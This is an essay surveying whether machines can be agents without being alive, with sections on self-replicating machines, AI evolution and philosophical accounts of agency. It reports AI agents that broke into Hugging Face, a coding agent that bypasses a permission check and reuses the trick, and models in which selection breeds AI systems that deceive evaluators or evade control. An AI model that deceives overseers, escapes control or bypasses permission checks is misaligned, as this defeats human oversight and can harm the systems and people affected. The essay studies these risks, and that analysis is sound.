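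A cell may depend on its particular materials even if quite different materials could support another kind of agent. Jaeger is at least as sceptical about machines as Soto and Sonnenschein, but he writes in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) that living matter differs from non-living matter in its organisation, not its composition. Bich and Arnellos take a position in between, arguing that autopoiesis needs components that can transform and replace one another as molecules do. This requirement excludes silicon chips as now made, but it doesn't specifically require proteins and DNA.

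The argument from norms is better. Soto and Sonnenschein cite the French anatomist Xavier Bichat, who observed that rocks and planets don't get ill. An organism can be healthy or sick because some conditions let it go on living and others don't. They ask whether an AI system or its creator would judge if the system's actions had succeeded. They conclude that any agency a machine appears to have belongs to the people who made it.

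This is clearly right about a thermostat, which has a target only because someone set it. But having a maker can't disqualify a machine from agency. People breed and train sheepdogs to herd sheep, and nobody thinks a sheepdog's agency is really the shepherd's. Soto and Sonnenschein could reasonably reply that the dog also keeps itself alive, but then their argument depends on self-maintenance, and the machine's human origin adds very little to it.

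### Jaeger's comparison of organisms and algorithms

Johannes Jaeger, of the University of Vienna, thinks people should stop using the term "AI agent". He argues that organisms differ from algorithms in three ways: they make themselves, don't separate hardware from software, and live in what he calls a large world.

On the first point, Jaeger mostly agrees with the biologists above, but he concedes that computers can simulate self-production. Researchers have known since John von Neumann's work on self-reproducing automata that a pattern in a computer can generate copies of itself. Jaeger doubts that any simulation could capture everything an organism can do. He cites mathematical arguments by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen and others, but doesn't set them out.

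Jaeger's point about hardware is easiest to see by comparing a cell with a Turing machine, the mathematician Alan Turing's idealised computer, in which a head reads symbols from a tape. Because the tape and the head are separate, the same program can run on many computers, and people can store it, erase it and load it again without harming it. In a cell, the genome is a bit like the tape, and the enzymes that read it are a bit like the head. But the cell makes those enzymes by reading the genome, as if the tape had to produce its own head. The enzymes also work only after folding into the right shape, which depends on chemical conditions that the whole cell maintains. To resemble a cell in this respect, an algorithm would have to build its own hardware, which Jaeger thinks would require far more flexible materials than engineers have now.

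Jaeger also argues that an algorithm operates in a small world, where every problem has a defined starting point, a defined target and a limited set of routes between them. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and they have to identify what matters before they can solve anything. Jaeger doesn't think an algorithm can do this, because it would need a well-defined set of options to search for what is relevant, and defining that set already requires knowing what is relevant.

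Jaeger's own example makes this less convincing. He says that even a bacterium can solve the problem, because it has evolved mechanisms that distinguish food from poison. But the bacterium has suitable receptors because of natural selection, not because it worked out for itself that sugar matters, and training might similarly equip a machine with suitable detectors. Jaeger would answer that nothing matters to the machine because it doesn't have to keep itself alive. That may be true, but it repeats the argument from self-making.

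In 2022, Jaeger, Andrea Roli and Stuart Kauffman had made the related claim that organisms find new uses for things, and that no list could state all of those uses in advance. A screwdriver can open a tin of paint, wedge a door or stir glue, and its further uses depend on what people need and what else is lying around. In a stranger example from biology, *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) describes tadpoles with eyes growing on their tails, where experimenters had transplanted them. The eyes connected to the spinal cord instead of the brain, but the tadpoles could still use them to learn visual tasks.

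This objection would be decisive against a program that could only choose from a list of uses its programmer had written. But a language model can output nearly any sentence people can write, including a description of nearly any use they can put into words. The set of possible outputs is fixed in advance, as Jaeger says, but nobody had to list the uses of a screwdriver to create it. So the claim that new uses can't be listed doesn't show that software can't find them. Jaeger separately argues that symbols have meaning only through living agents, and it is hard to see what a machine could do that would count as evidence against this.

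Pezzulo and Levin draw nearly the opposite lesson from biology. They want engineers to build life's design principles into autonomous machines, including parts that are themselves active and systems that continually reconstruct their own abilities. (Levin's laboratory receives funding from a company that wants to work on AI inspired by biology.)

Some of Jaeger's claims about the limits of AI have held up poorly. He wrote that there had been very little progress in 70 years on common sense, among other things. Barandiaran and Almendros report that language models have since passed several tests of common sense, including some designed to be especially hard for them. Jaeger also thought it extremely unlikely that an autonomous AI would run free outside its computational environment, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face came fairly close to doing that. But these are mistakes about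 what algorithms can do, and his account of what organisms are could still be correct.

### From "every known agent is alive" to "only the living can be agents"

This inference is weak as an induction from past cases. In 1900, every known chess player was human, but that was a poor reason to think that only humans could ever play chess. The biologists need another reason to think that agency depends on life.

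Some biologists argue that only a self-maintaining system has norms of its own. But if they build self-maintenance into the definition of an agent, they can't count it as a discovery that every known agent is alive, because the definition already excludes nearly everything else. People who care about functional agency will reject the premise anyway and point to AlphaZero as a counterexample. Neither side can appeal to an agreed theory. The John Templeton Foundation (2023), a philanthropic organisation that publishes on biological agency, acknowledges that there is no widely accepted account of what agency is or how it arises.

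Several of the biologists' reasons are true of present machines but need not be true of future ones. People build the hardware, programs can't manufacture replacement chips for themselves, and software moves easily from one computer to another. Jaeger himself says that engineers separate software from hardware for practical reasons, so that one computer can do many jobs. In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) limit their claim to the present, writing that fully autonomous, self-producing systems are "currently" only biological.

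If the arguments from historicity and material specificity succeeded, they would rule out machine agency however far engineering advanced, but they are the least convincing of the grounds. Rosen's argument about simulation doesn't depend on the state of engineering either. Even if it is sound, it applies to programs that imitate organisms, and a robot that physically made its own parts wouldn't be a simulation.

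The requirement that an agent's norms come from its own organisation is also a matter of principle, and it is much harder to dismiss. It gives a good reason to deny that today's AI systems are biological agents, and making them more intelligent wouldn't change that. But it excludes only machines whose organisation generates no norms, so to exclude all machines, one would have to show that nobody can build a machine whose organisation does generate them.

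Jaeger nearly rules out machine agency by definition. He uses "machine" for a mechanism whose purpose comes from an external agent, so a device that acquired its own purposes would no longer be a machine in his sense. He also predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory. Such a creation might well count as alive. If so, it would still be true that only living things are agents, but that would no longer be a reason to think people can't make an agent.

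## The warning about self-sustaining machines of low intelligence

Ali Hossaini shares the biologists' view of what an agent is, but he thinks people might build one, on purpose or by accident, long before they build a superintelligent machine. He calls it a *biodigital agent*, meaning a machine that seeks energy and reproduces as organisms do. Hossaini argues that such a machine could be dangerous without being clever, just as bacteria kill more people than smart bombs do.

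Hossaini argues that agency came long before intelligence, since bacteria fed, moved and divided for billions of years before any animal had a brain. He thinks agency depends on energy rather than on intelligence. Every physical structure tends to run down, which is why machines wear out and DNA falls apart outside a cell. Organisms resist this by capturing energy and using it to rebuild themselves, and they reproduce before they fail.

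Systems biologists call the continual interaction between an organism and its environment structural coupling. Hossaini thinks engineers are beginning to build machines that interact with their surroundings in a similar way. The engineers give a machine a few imperatives, an energy supply and a body, and useful behaviour emerges from the interaction without every step being programmed. Hossaini argues that if such a machine could also make its own replacements, it could spread like smallpox or zebra mussels. Zebra mussels are small shellfish that reached North America in the 1980s, probably in ships' ballast water, and now clog the intake pipes of power stations with no understanding of what they are doing.

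Hossaini also compares the arrival of machine agency to the Cambrian explosion, when animals rapidly became more diverse and complex. But the Cambrian explosion came roughly three billion years after the first cells, so the history of life gives little reason to expect such an explosion soon after agency appears. He also admits that nobody has a framework for judging whether machines could evolve in this way, which makes it hard to see how he can rank this threat as more plausible than an intelligence explosion.

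### Bees, slime mould and a robot

Hossaini's evidence comes from three studies of simple systems that do surprisingly difficult things. In one, bees can learn to land on a pattern with two shapes instead of one with four. Vasas and Chittka (2018), in *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons*, reproduced these choices with a simulated circuit of just four neurons. The first neuron responds to changes in brightness, such as those a bee sees as it flies over a shape. It sends a strong signal to a second neuron, which registers recent changes, and a weak one to a third, which slowly builds up a total. The fourth neuron subtracts the total from the recent signal, so its output falls as the bee passes over more shapes. The simulated bee leaves if this output drops below about 0.8, but lands if it runs out of shapes first.

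Four neurons are enough because the bee flies over the shapes one at a time, from one or two centimetres away, so the circuit never has to interpret the whole pattern. MaBouDi, Galpayage Dona and colleagues (2020), in *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns*, found that bumblebees scan this way too. But Vasas and Chittka supplied the flight path themselves, using either a recording of a real bee or an idealised route. They also tuned the circuit by hand, according to *Numerical Cognition Based on Precise Counting with a Single Spiking Neuron*. The circuit shows that counting takes less machinery than one might think, but this is a finding about intelligence rather than agency, because the circuit doesn't fly, look for sugar or go hungry.

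The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a better example, because it is alive. It is a single large cell that changes shape to avoid light. Zhu, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Remarkable problem-solving ability of unicellular amoeboid organism and its mechanism*, used this to make it work on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. As they increased the number of cities from four to eight, the number of possible round trips rose from 3 to 2,520, but the time the mould took to find a reasonably good one grew only linearly. (An ordinary laptop could check all 2,520 almost instantly, so the result is impressive mainly because the mould has no brain.)

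The mould's own goal was to avoid the light, and the researchers set up the experiment so that avoiding it solved their puzzle. Hossaini adds that digital systems modelled on the mould's way of searching can also solve the puzzle. But light can't harm those systems, so they lack what made the mould's behaviour a case of agency.

Hossaini's third example, from a 1998 paper by Scheier, Pfeifer and Kuniyoshi, is a crude robot with a simple neural network that learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. He reports that its limited vision, movement and memory helped because they simplified the problem. This example comes closest to what he has in mind, since the robot had a body and learned from its surroundings. But he doesn't report that it found its own power or made any of its parts. He writes that such a machine could do widespread harm if it could produce its own replacements, an ability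 that accounts for most of the difference between the robot and a zebra mussel.

The studies support the claim that complex behaviour needs little intelligence, but give no evidence that machines are close to sustaining themselves. Soto and Sonnenschein, in their reply to Hossaini, argue that the pressing danger is the harm AI does because of the aims and ethical standards of the people who design and use it, not machine agency.

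### What an energy rule would catch

Hossaini wants engineers to regulate machine agency much as they regulate electrical wiring. He is sceptical of attempts to teach machines morality, given how much people disagree about it, and prefers standards that are universal and measurable. He mainly proposes a standard against machines that harvest energy directly from their environment. He also suggests energy audits of digital systems, presumably because even a hidden program has to use electricity.

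A third proposal is a Search for Emergent Agency on the Internet, or SEATI, named after the search for alien radio signals. It would look for unusual patterns in flows of energy and information, since "for all we know" biodigital agents already inhabit the world's networks. If the search found one, people would contain it with methods from epidemiology.

Containment is probably the most useful of these ideas, because it doesn't require a definition of agency. Isolating infected computers and tracing how a program spread would also help against an ordinary computer worm. The search would produce more false alarms, because criminals already secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, and that mining would look far more suspicious than a small self-sustaining program.

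A bigger problem with the energy standard is that a strict version would ban machines that can't reproduce. It would ban a solar-powered lawnmower that parks itself in the sun when its battery runs low, because the mower seeks energy directly from its environment. It would also ban a solar-powered Mars rover such as NASA's Opportunity, which operated for over fourteen years until a dust storm blocked the sunlight in 2018. Neither machine can make even a simple part such as a screw, so neither could multiply and overrun a planet.

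Suppose a software agent earns money by programming for clients online and spends it on rented servers. Whenever it has saved enough, it rents another server and starts a copy of itself there. The standard doesn't apply to this agent because it harvests no energy, since the company that owns the servers buys the electricity. Yet the agent resembles an invasive species much more closely than the mower or the rover does. An energy audit would probably miss it too, because the auditors would see a paying customer for all the electricity. Extending the standard to machines that get energy indirectly wouldn't help, because the standard would then cover every program that runs on a computer.

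Hossaini seems to have arrived at the wrong criterion by confusing two ideas. He uses "to autocatalyze" to describe a machine seeking energy directly from its environment, but autocatalysis means making one's own components, and he uses the word that way elsewhere in the essay. Barandiaran's protocell is autocatalytic because it uses up one molecule of A and produces two. A solar panel turns sunlight into electricity without making more solar panels.

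The comparison with zebra mussels depends on machines reproducing, which the energy standard doesn't address. A standard against machines that build complete copies of themselves would fit the argument better and would still allow the mower and the rover. Software would need a separate rule, because a program can copy itself without manufacturing anything.

### Breeding AI, or letting it run wild

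Hossaini wonders whether software on the internet might already be evolving. He notes that computer viruses don't mutate spontaneously, as far as anyone knows, and that they could become dangerously unpredictable if they did. Other writers have developed the evolutionary argument much further. Their versions don't require a machine to gather energy or make its own parts, because natural selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in how many copies each variant leaves.

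In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that AI systems would meet these conditions because companies and armies compete. If one company tells its AI agent never to break the law and a rival tells its agent only not to get caught, the rival's agent has more options. It will therefore tend to do better, and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks concluded that the most successful agents would probably be deceptive, power-seeking and indifferent to human interests. He also expected this to happen quickly, since many generations of AI could pass in the time it takes to raise one human.

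Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but deny that selfishness follows. They point out that farmers and dog breeders have produced docile animals by selection, and that people likewise choose which AI systems to keep and can choose obedient ones. AI also changes by large, deliberate redesigns, and developers borrow ideas from one another, so its evolution is much less blind than that of wild animals. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI could be a grave danger if it "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

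In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in the journal *PNAS* that domestication is a poor guide to AI. Breeders selected animals for traits that don't help them escape human control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might help it escape. Like Hossaini, they think AI could become dangerous well before it matches human intelligence. Their example, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, is the rabies virus, which has evolved to manipulate mammals without being intelligent. They warn that imperfect control selects for AI systems that evade it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria, so they want humans to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

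Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess computers have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This is true, but being good at chess doesn't help a program escape from anything. Being good at finding flaws in software does, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face demonstrated. (Those agents had not evolved in the wild, so they are evidence that capable AI can be hard to control, not that evolution makes it so.)

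Boudry is more persuasive about how close uncontrolled evolution is. Müller and his co-authors see a step towards it in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. But humans chose the tests, so Boudry considers the process a form of breeding. He thinks the closest thing to feral AI is a computer virus, and notes that some viruses already rewrite their own code to evade antivirus software. Defenders have kept up with them for decades without a catastrophe.

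In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that even breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a very complex system only by its behaviour and may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders worked this way for thousands of years. They did, but software, unlike an animal, can be copied, so a flaw that people miss could spread to a million computers overnight.

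Despite these disagreements, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Under such a ban, regulators would need to recognise dangerous systems in advance. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes measurable thresholds for when an AI system's ability to evolve calls for special controls. Hossaini also emphasised measurement, but the ability to evolve is a better thing to measure. It distinguishes the software agent on rented servers, whose copies could begin to differ, from a solar mower, which has no offspring.

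Breeding could also produce harmful traits while humans fully control it. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models programs that design their own successors, while humans decide how much computing power to give each program's successors. That amount is the program's fitness. The population changes according to y(t+1) = QFy(t), where y lists the amount of each program, F multiplies each amount by the program's fitness, and Q contains the probabilities that one program will design another.

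Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model, because a good program might design bad successors. But Harris proves that average fitness will approach the highest reachable value if that value is finite and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only ever reproduces itself.

He then supposes that fitness has two parts, f = f_C + f_D, where f_C is the reward for real capability and f_D is the reward for deceiving human evaluators. If the two parts evolve independently, the total is highest only when both are, so selection produces programs that are both very capable and very deceptive. For example, suppose an honest program has a fitness of 10, an equally capable but deceptive one has a fitness of 13, and each simply copies itself. The ratio of deceptive to honest programs grows by a factor of 1.3 every generation, so a population that starts with equal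 numbers reaches nearly 14 to 1 after ten generations.

This weakens the reassurance that people are only breeding AI, because breeders get the traits they reward, which may not be the ones they want. Harris suggests basing rewards on objective tasks instead of human judgement, though he accepts that programs might still game them. Boudry thinks deception currently lowers an AI system's fitness, since companies retrain models that deceive people. That would make f_D negative, but only for deception that the companies detect. The model also leaves out much, including communication between AI systems and their reactions to human behaviour.

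A bad trait can spread through ordinary software in much the same way. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check, saves the trick as a reusable skill and earns a high score. The agent then uses the trick in later work, and a new model trained on that work may inherit it. This can happen even if the agent has no desires or metabolism.

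These arguments support Hossaini's claim that machines could be harmful without being alive or very clever, but they don't support his relative lack of concern about intelligence. Random changes to a program usually break it, and *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) finds that natural selection can be extremely slow when the better-adapted lineage starts rare. More capable systems can redesign themselves deliberately, so they may arrive much sooner at whatever behaviour a badly chosen objective rewards. Some harmful traits also depend on ability. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that an agent might become more deceptive only once it can deceive others reliably.

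## The view that machines can be agents without being alive

Hossaini and the other biologists decide whether something is an agent by looking at how it is organised, while many philosophers and computer scientists look at how it behaves. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, compares the biologists' approach to that of a physiologist, who looks for the internal mechanisms that make action possible. The behavioural approach is more like that of a field biologist who meets an unknown species and can only watch it and interact with it. If observers can make sense of a thing's behaviour only by supposing that it acts, they conclude that it is an agent, without needing to know whether it has a metabolism.

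### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett gave this approach its best-known form. He distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that the thing will work as its maker intended, so an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as having beliefs and desires and predicts that it will do what makes sense given them.

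Any of these stances could in principle predict a chess program's next move. But the physical stance would mean following currents through billions of transistors, and the design stance would mean working through the program by hand. A decent player taking the intentional stance can simply assume that the program wants to win, notice that its opponent has left a queen undefended, and predict that it will take the queen. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Dennett's definition of an intentional system as anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" from this stance.

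Describing a machine as an agent can be more than a manner of speaking. If we suppose that a chess program wants to win, we can predict its moves in positions that nobody has seen before. Wong describes sceptics who put talk of AI doing things on a level with talk of scarecrows scaring off birds, but supposing that a scarecrow wants to frighten crows tells us nothing new about it, since it will stand in the field either way. The program and the scarecrow behave differently, whatever the observer imagines.

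*Agents and Devices* (2018) proposes a way to put a number on the difference. People can describe any physical system either as an agent, which pursues goals, or as a device, which responds mechanically to its inputs. The method takes a record of what a system observed and did. It finds the goal that best explains the record, then separately finds the best mechanical rule, allowing for occasional random lapses in both cases. If the two kinds of description seemed equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is

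P = L_agent / (L_agent + L_device)

where each L is the probability of the recorded behaviour under that description. For example, if the best goal makes a robot's path through a maze three times as probable as the best mechanical rule does, P is 3/4. The result is still a subjective probability, because it depends partly on which goals and rules one found plausible to begin with.

### Free will in a deterministic machine

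List extends this approach to free will. He thinks a system has free will if it acts on something like beliefs and desires, has more than one possible course of action, and controls what it does through its own beliefs and goals. He judges whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether a good explanation of its behaviour has to assume that it does.

Critics often deny that language models have beliefs, because a model may give different people inconsistent answers. List replies that a model trained only to predict text may still come to represent the world, because doing so improves its predictions. He cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual neurons in language models that encode positions in space and time.

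List uses "control" to mean that a system's goals make the difference to what it does. For example, he raises his arm in a committee vote because he intends to vote yes. He would keep his arm down without that intention, and with it he would raise his arm even if some of his neurons had fired slightly differently. The intention therefore explains the action better than any exact pattern of neural firing does. Similarly, if a user tells an AI agent to book the fastest flights instead of the cheapest, and its choices change to match in hundreds of searches, its goal explains those choices better than a list of the numbers in its processor would.

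List argues that a machine can be deterministic in its components and still have alternatives when we describe it as an agent. Its microstate, which is the exact state of every component, allows only one next state. But beliefs and goals belong to a coarser description, the macrostate, and many microstates can amount to the same macrostate. Suppose that two microstates, a₁ and a₂, both amount to an AI agent deciding between a train and a plane. By fixed rules, a₁ leads to the train and a₂ leads to the plane, so the macrostate has two possible successors even though each microstate has only one.

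Anyone who knew the microstate would know the outcome, so these alternatives might only reflect our ignorance. The same is true of a tossed coin, which doesn't choose to land on heads. List claims that determinism at a lower level is no objection if the best explanation of a system treats it as choosing. He doesn't claim that two possible successors are enough for a choice. In a survey he cites, almost 60% of philosophers accepted the weaker conclusion that determinism doesn't rule out free will, although some of them think that free will doesn't require alternatives.

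List doesn't want to give free will to thermostats, so he adds that treating a system as a choosing agent must explain its behavior better than not doing so. A thermostat fails this test because it is easy to explain as a switch. He thinks a chess computer fails too, because one can describe it as a function that assigns a next position to each board position. The chess example is less convincing, because nobody could use such a function to predict a strong program's moves, and List concedes in a footnote that one may need the program's goal to write the function down.

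The chess example also raises the question of whose explanations count. If a system has free will because other explanations of it are too complicated for humans, then a being with unlimited computing power might find no free will anywhere, even in humans. List's point about control is probably his best answer. That being could predict List's arm movements from his neurons, but to explain what they depended on, it would still have to mention his intention. This answer works equally well for machines.

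Another objection is that AI systems act only when someone prompts them. List compares a system on standby to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant but not absent. He also imagines a military drone that guards a coastline for long periods and deals with threats its makers didn't foresee. AI agents that work for hours after one instruction already resemble the drone more than they resemble the chatbots of 2023.

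The Nobles' view is close to List's in one respect. In their 2017 paper, they write that people can ascribe goals to organisms by observing their behaviour. If observation is enough to show that a slime mould has goals, it should also be enough for a machine that behaves in the same way. The Nobles could reply that nothing can behave so flexibly without harnessing chance, but they haven't shown this. List thinks it is a mistake to look for indeterministic algorithms or unpredictable behaviour. His friends can predict that he will order a soft drink because he dislikes alcohol, but he still chooses it.

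### Scoring a thermostat, a bacterium and an AI agent

A simple yes or no leaves out a lot, since a system can be good at planning but unable to do anything without help. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, therefore describes agency along five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness** is seeking or maintaining certain states in many different situations. At a high level, the system also works out which action has the best expected outcome, instead of relying on habit.
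- **Autonomy** is starting to act without someone else's intervention. A highly autonomous system also relies mainly on what it has learned, and can develop goals that its designer didn't give it.
- **Efficacy** is affecting the world without needing someone else to carry out the action.
- **Planning** is making decisions that depend on one another over a long period. Even the minimal level requires having learned that some things are worth doing because of what they make possible later.
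- **Intentionality** is acting for reasons. Dung suggests that having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons, then endorse or revise them, is enough for this.

Dung places bacteria and chatbots on some of these dimensions, but he doesn't score thermostats or today's AI agents. His criteria suggest roughly the following.

| | Thermostat | Bacterium | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal at most | Minimal | At least minimal, perhaps high |
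| Autonomy | Starts itself but learns nothing | Starts itself but inherits most of its behaviour | Usually needs an instruction, but has learned most of what it can do |
| Efficacy | Controls the heating and nothing else | Acts directly on its surroundings | High on computers, low elsewhere |
| Planning | None | Little or none | Hours or days ahead |
| Intentionality | None | None | Disputed |

The AI agent's score for intentionality is uncertain because it can write down and revise reasons, but those reasons may not drive its behaviour. Its score for efficacy depends on how closely people supervise it. Dung gives a low score to systems that act while a human monitors and corrects them, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without anyone's help.

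Dung says that one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. By that standard, neither the bacterium nor the AI agent has more agency. The AI agent plans far better, but the bacterium needs nobody to start it and can act directly on the physical world. The AI agent doesn't even clearly have more agency than the thermostat, which turns on the heating without being asked. This advantage is small, though, because a developer can make an AI agent start itself by adding a timer.

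None of the five dimensions includes metabolism or self-repair, but this doesn't refute the biologists, because Dung assumes from the start that artificial agents are conceivable. Dung's reason is that a theory that excluded them couldn't describe how AI systems differ in agency. The biologists who define agents as self-maintaining make the opposite assumption. Dung does offer one argument, that it would be implausible to deny agency to a machine that behaved and functioned exactly like a human. Soto and Sonnenschein could answer that such a machine would also have to maintain itself.

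### Floridi's agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi, founding director of the Digital Ethics Center at Yale, accepts that AI systems are agents but denies that they are intelligent. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he writes that "we have liberated agency from intelligence". By agency he means the ability to act successfully and learn to do better. A sea wave can knock down a wall but can't learn to do it better, so it lacks this kind of agency. In his view, ChatGPT has it because training improved its answers, even though it doesn't understand them.

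Floridi, Schismenos and Perperidis (2025) discuss the reasons for this view in a published conversation. Floridi points out that a visitor who sees only clean dishes can't tell whether a person or a dishwasher washed them. He thinks that a reader likewise can't tell from an AI system's text how the system produced it. He also imagines a person and an AI system putting together the same million-piece jigsaw. The person sees a picture emerging, but for the AI system every piece is white, and it finds the right places by comparing shapes an enormous number of times.

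The Nobles say the reverse, that AI is intelligent but not an agent. Much of this disagreement comes from the two sides using the words differently. The Nobles call AI intelligent because it stores knowledge and solves problems, and deny that it is an agent because it has no purposes of its own. Floridi calls it an agent because it acts successfully, and denies that it is intelligent because it doesn't understand anything. Both could accept that AI solves problems without understanding anything or having purposes of its own.

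Even so, the choice of words affects the practical conclusions people draw. The Nobles play down the threat from AI, whereas Floridi thinks this new kind of agency matters for governance and regulation. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent* summarises a lecture in which he argues that AI systems have significant consequences without understanding or intending anything. He therefore thinks people should ask what kind of agency these systems have instead of debating whether they really think.

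Floridi is right that a machine's output doesn't show how the machine produced it, but researchers can also look inside. Gurnee and Tegmark found neurons in a language model that are some evidence it does more than match shapes, since it seems to build a rough map of the places it reads about. Floridi's 2023 examples of failure, which include simple arithmetic and a riddle about the only daughter of Laura's mother, are also long out of date. These points don't prove that models understand what they write, but they make it harder to treat their lack of understanding as obvious.

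Chai and Railton argue that intelligence developed in nature largely because acting in the world gave organisms better ways to learn and solve problems. If the same is true of machines, agency and intelligence may be harder to separate than either side suggests, and developers who want more intelligence will have a reason to build more agency.

### Whether agency depends on a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that agreeing on a definition of agency would not settle the dispute, even though so much of it is about words. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, but they start from the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, which they divide into four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that checking any of these conditions requires first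 making a choice that the facts don't settle.

They take their example of a boundary from the physicist Niels Bohr. A person who feels her way with a stick uses it almost as a part of her body, so one could draw her boundary at her hand or at the end of the stick. Whether a system is the source of its actions can depend on which variables one includes in a causal model. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change in behaviour. A program that always gives the same answer to the same question adapts its answers to the questions, but the rule it follows never changes.

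Behaviour alone does not determine a system's goal, partly for a mathematical reason. Researchers who try to infer a goal from behaviour often represent it as a reward, a number for each thing that might happen. If the reward is always zero, every course of action earns the same total and is therefore optimal, so any behaviour is consistent with complete indifference. At the other extreme, one could attribute to a thermostat stuck at 20 degrees the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees, or to a rock the goal of rolling downhill. Excluding such goals takes a further principle, such as Dennett's requirement that the goal be useful for explaining the behaviour.

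Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but police measure a car's speed relative to the road, not its passengers, because that is what matters for safety. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame for agency, and they have not yet defined frames mathematically or formally proved their claim.

The biologists frame a system by the boundary it makes for itself, such as a bacterium's membrane. This is useful for finding out how the bacterium stays alive, but not for predicting what an AI agent will do next on a company's servers.

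### Whether organisms are agents

In comparing machines with organisms, the biologists assume that organisms really are agents. Not everyone agrees. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology at the University of Bristol, distinguishes the claim that organisms are agents from the claim that they behave as if they were. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?*, he thinks that "agency" is often just a fancy word for plasticity, the ability to respond to the same stimulus in different ways. Biologists have always known that organisms have it.

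Moss (2024), in *Concepts of Agency*, summarises the range of meanings of "agent" that Okasha identifies, from a minimal one, anything whose action has an internal source, to a maximal one, which requires the action to express a prior mental intention. A bacterium easily meets the minimal standard but almost certainly not the maximal one, so the claim that all organisms are agents is either unsurprising or very hard to believe, unless its defenders can find a useful meaning in between.

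James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne argue in *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025) that biological agency is a concept without a research programme. They accept that bacteria and trees seem to pursue goals, but they explain this by natural selection. Organisms whose traits helped them survive and reproduce left more descendants, so their descendants behave as though they were trying to survive and reproduce. Humans and perhaps some other animals also have goals in a psychological sense, because they can represent what they want. DiFrisco and Gawne think that, given these two explanations, a third kind of goal shared by yeast, ferns and mammals would explain nothing more.

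They also doubt that anyone could identify such goals by observation. Animals reliably die, and gravity reliably keeps them near the ground, but nobody thinks that these are their goals. Biologists can't assume that an organism aims to survive, either. In *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, the males mate so frantically that they become ill and die soon after the breeding season, whereas males that researchers keep away from females live longer. To find out whether this behavior is adaptive, a biologist has to count offspring, and the idea of agency doesn't help with that.

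This example is a problem for biologists who derive an organism's norms from its self-maintenance, because the male pursues something that destroys him. They could reply that reproduction maintains the lineage, but then the norm no longer comes from the individual's own organisation.

DiFrisco and Gawne also object to treating agency as a matter of degree merely because it evolved gradually. Birds evolved from wingless dinosaurs, but saying that those dinosaurs could fly a little explains nothing. The objection is weaker against Dung, whose dimensions of agency describe abilities that one can test separately, such as planning.

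Defenders of biological agency reply that DiFrisco and Gawne have misunderstood them. Sonia Sultan, a Wesleyan University biologist whose work the two critics dispute, told Quanta Magazine that agency is a physical result of natural processes and involves no conscious desire. She considers its existence a testable hypothesis. In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, the science writer Philip Ball accepts that it would take strong evidence to show that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency, but argues that DiFrisco and Gawne have chosen too broad a target.

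Quanta Magazine's essay adds that an organism's choices can influence its evolution. If some animals try a new food, natural selection may begin to favour traits that help them eat it, even though no gene made them try it. In another example, a hare runs from a fox. The hare's genes helped build its brain but didn't determine whether it would dart left or right. DiFrisco accepts that behaviour can be flexible. He says that "the hare's decision" is a convenient name for a complicated mechanism that can respond to the fox's position. Dennett and List say something similar about high-level explanations in general, except that List thinks such explanations can be evidence of something real.

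Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, take a more practical view. They find that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter and need less computation than step-by-step ones, and can suggest hypotheses about how something works. These are good reasons to talk about an organism's goals, but engineers have the same reasons to talk about a machine's. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, sets a stricter standard, which includes showing that explanations can't do without agency. This requirement is much like List's test, although Fulda applies it to organisms.

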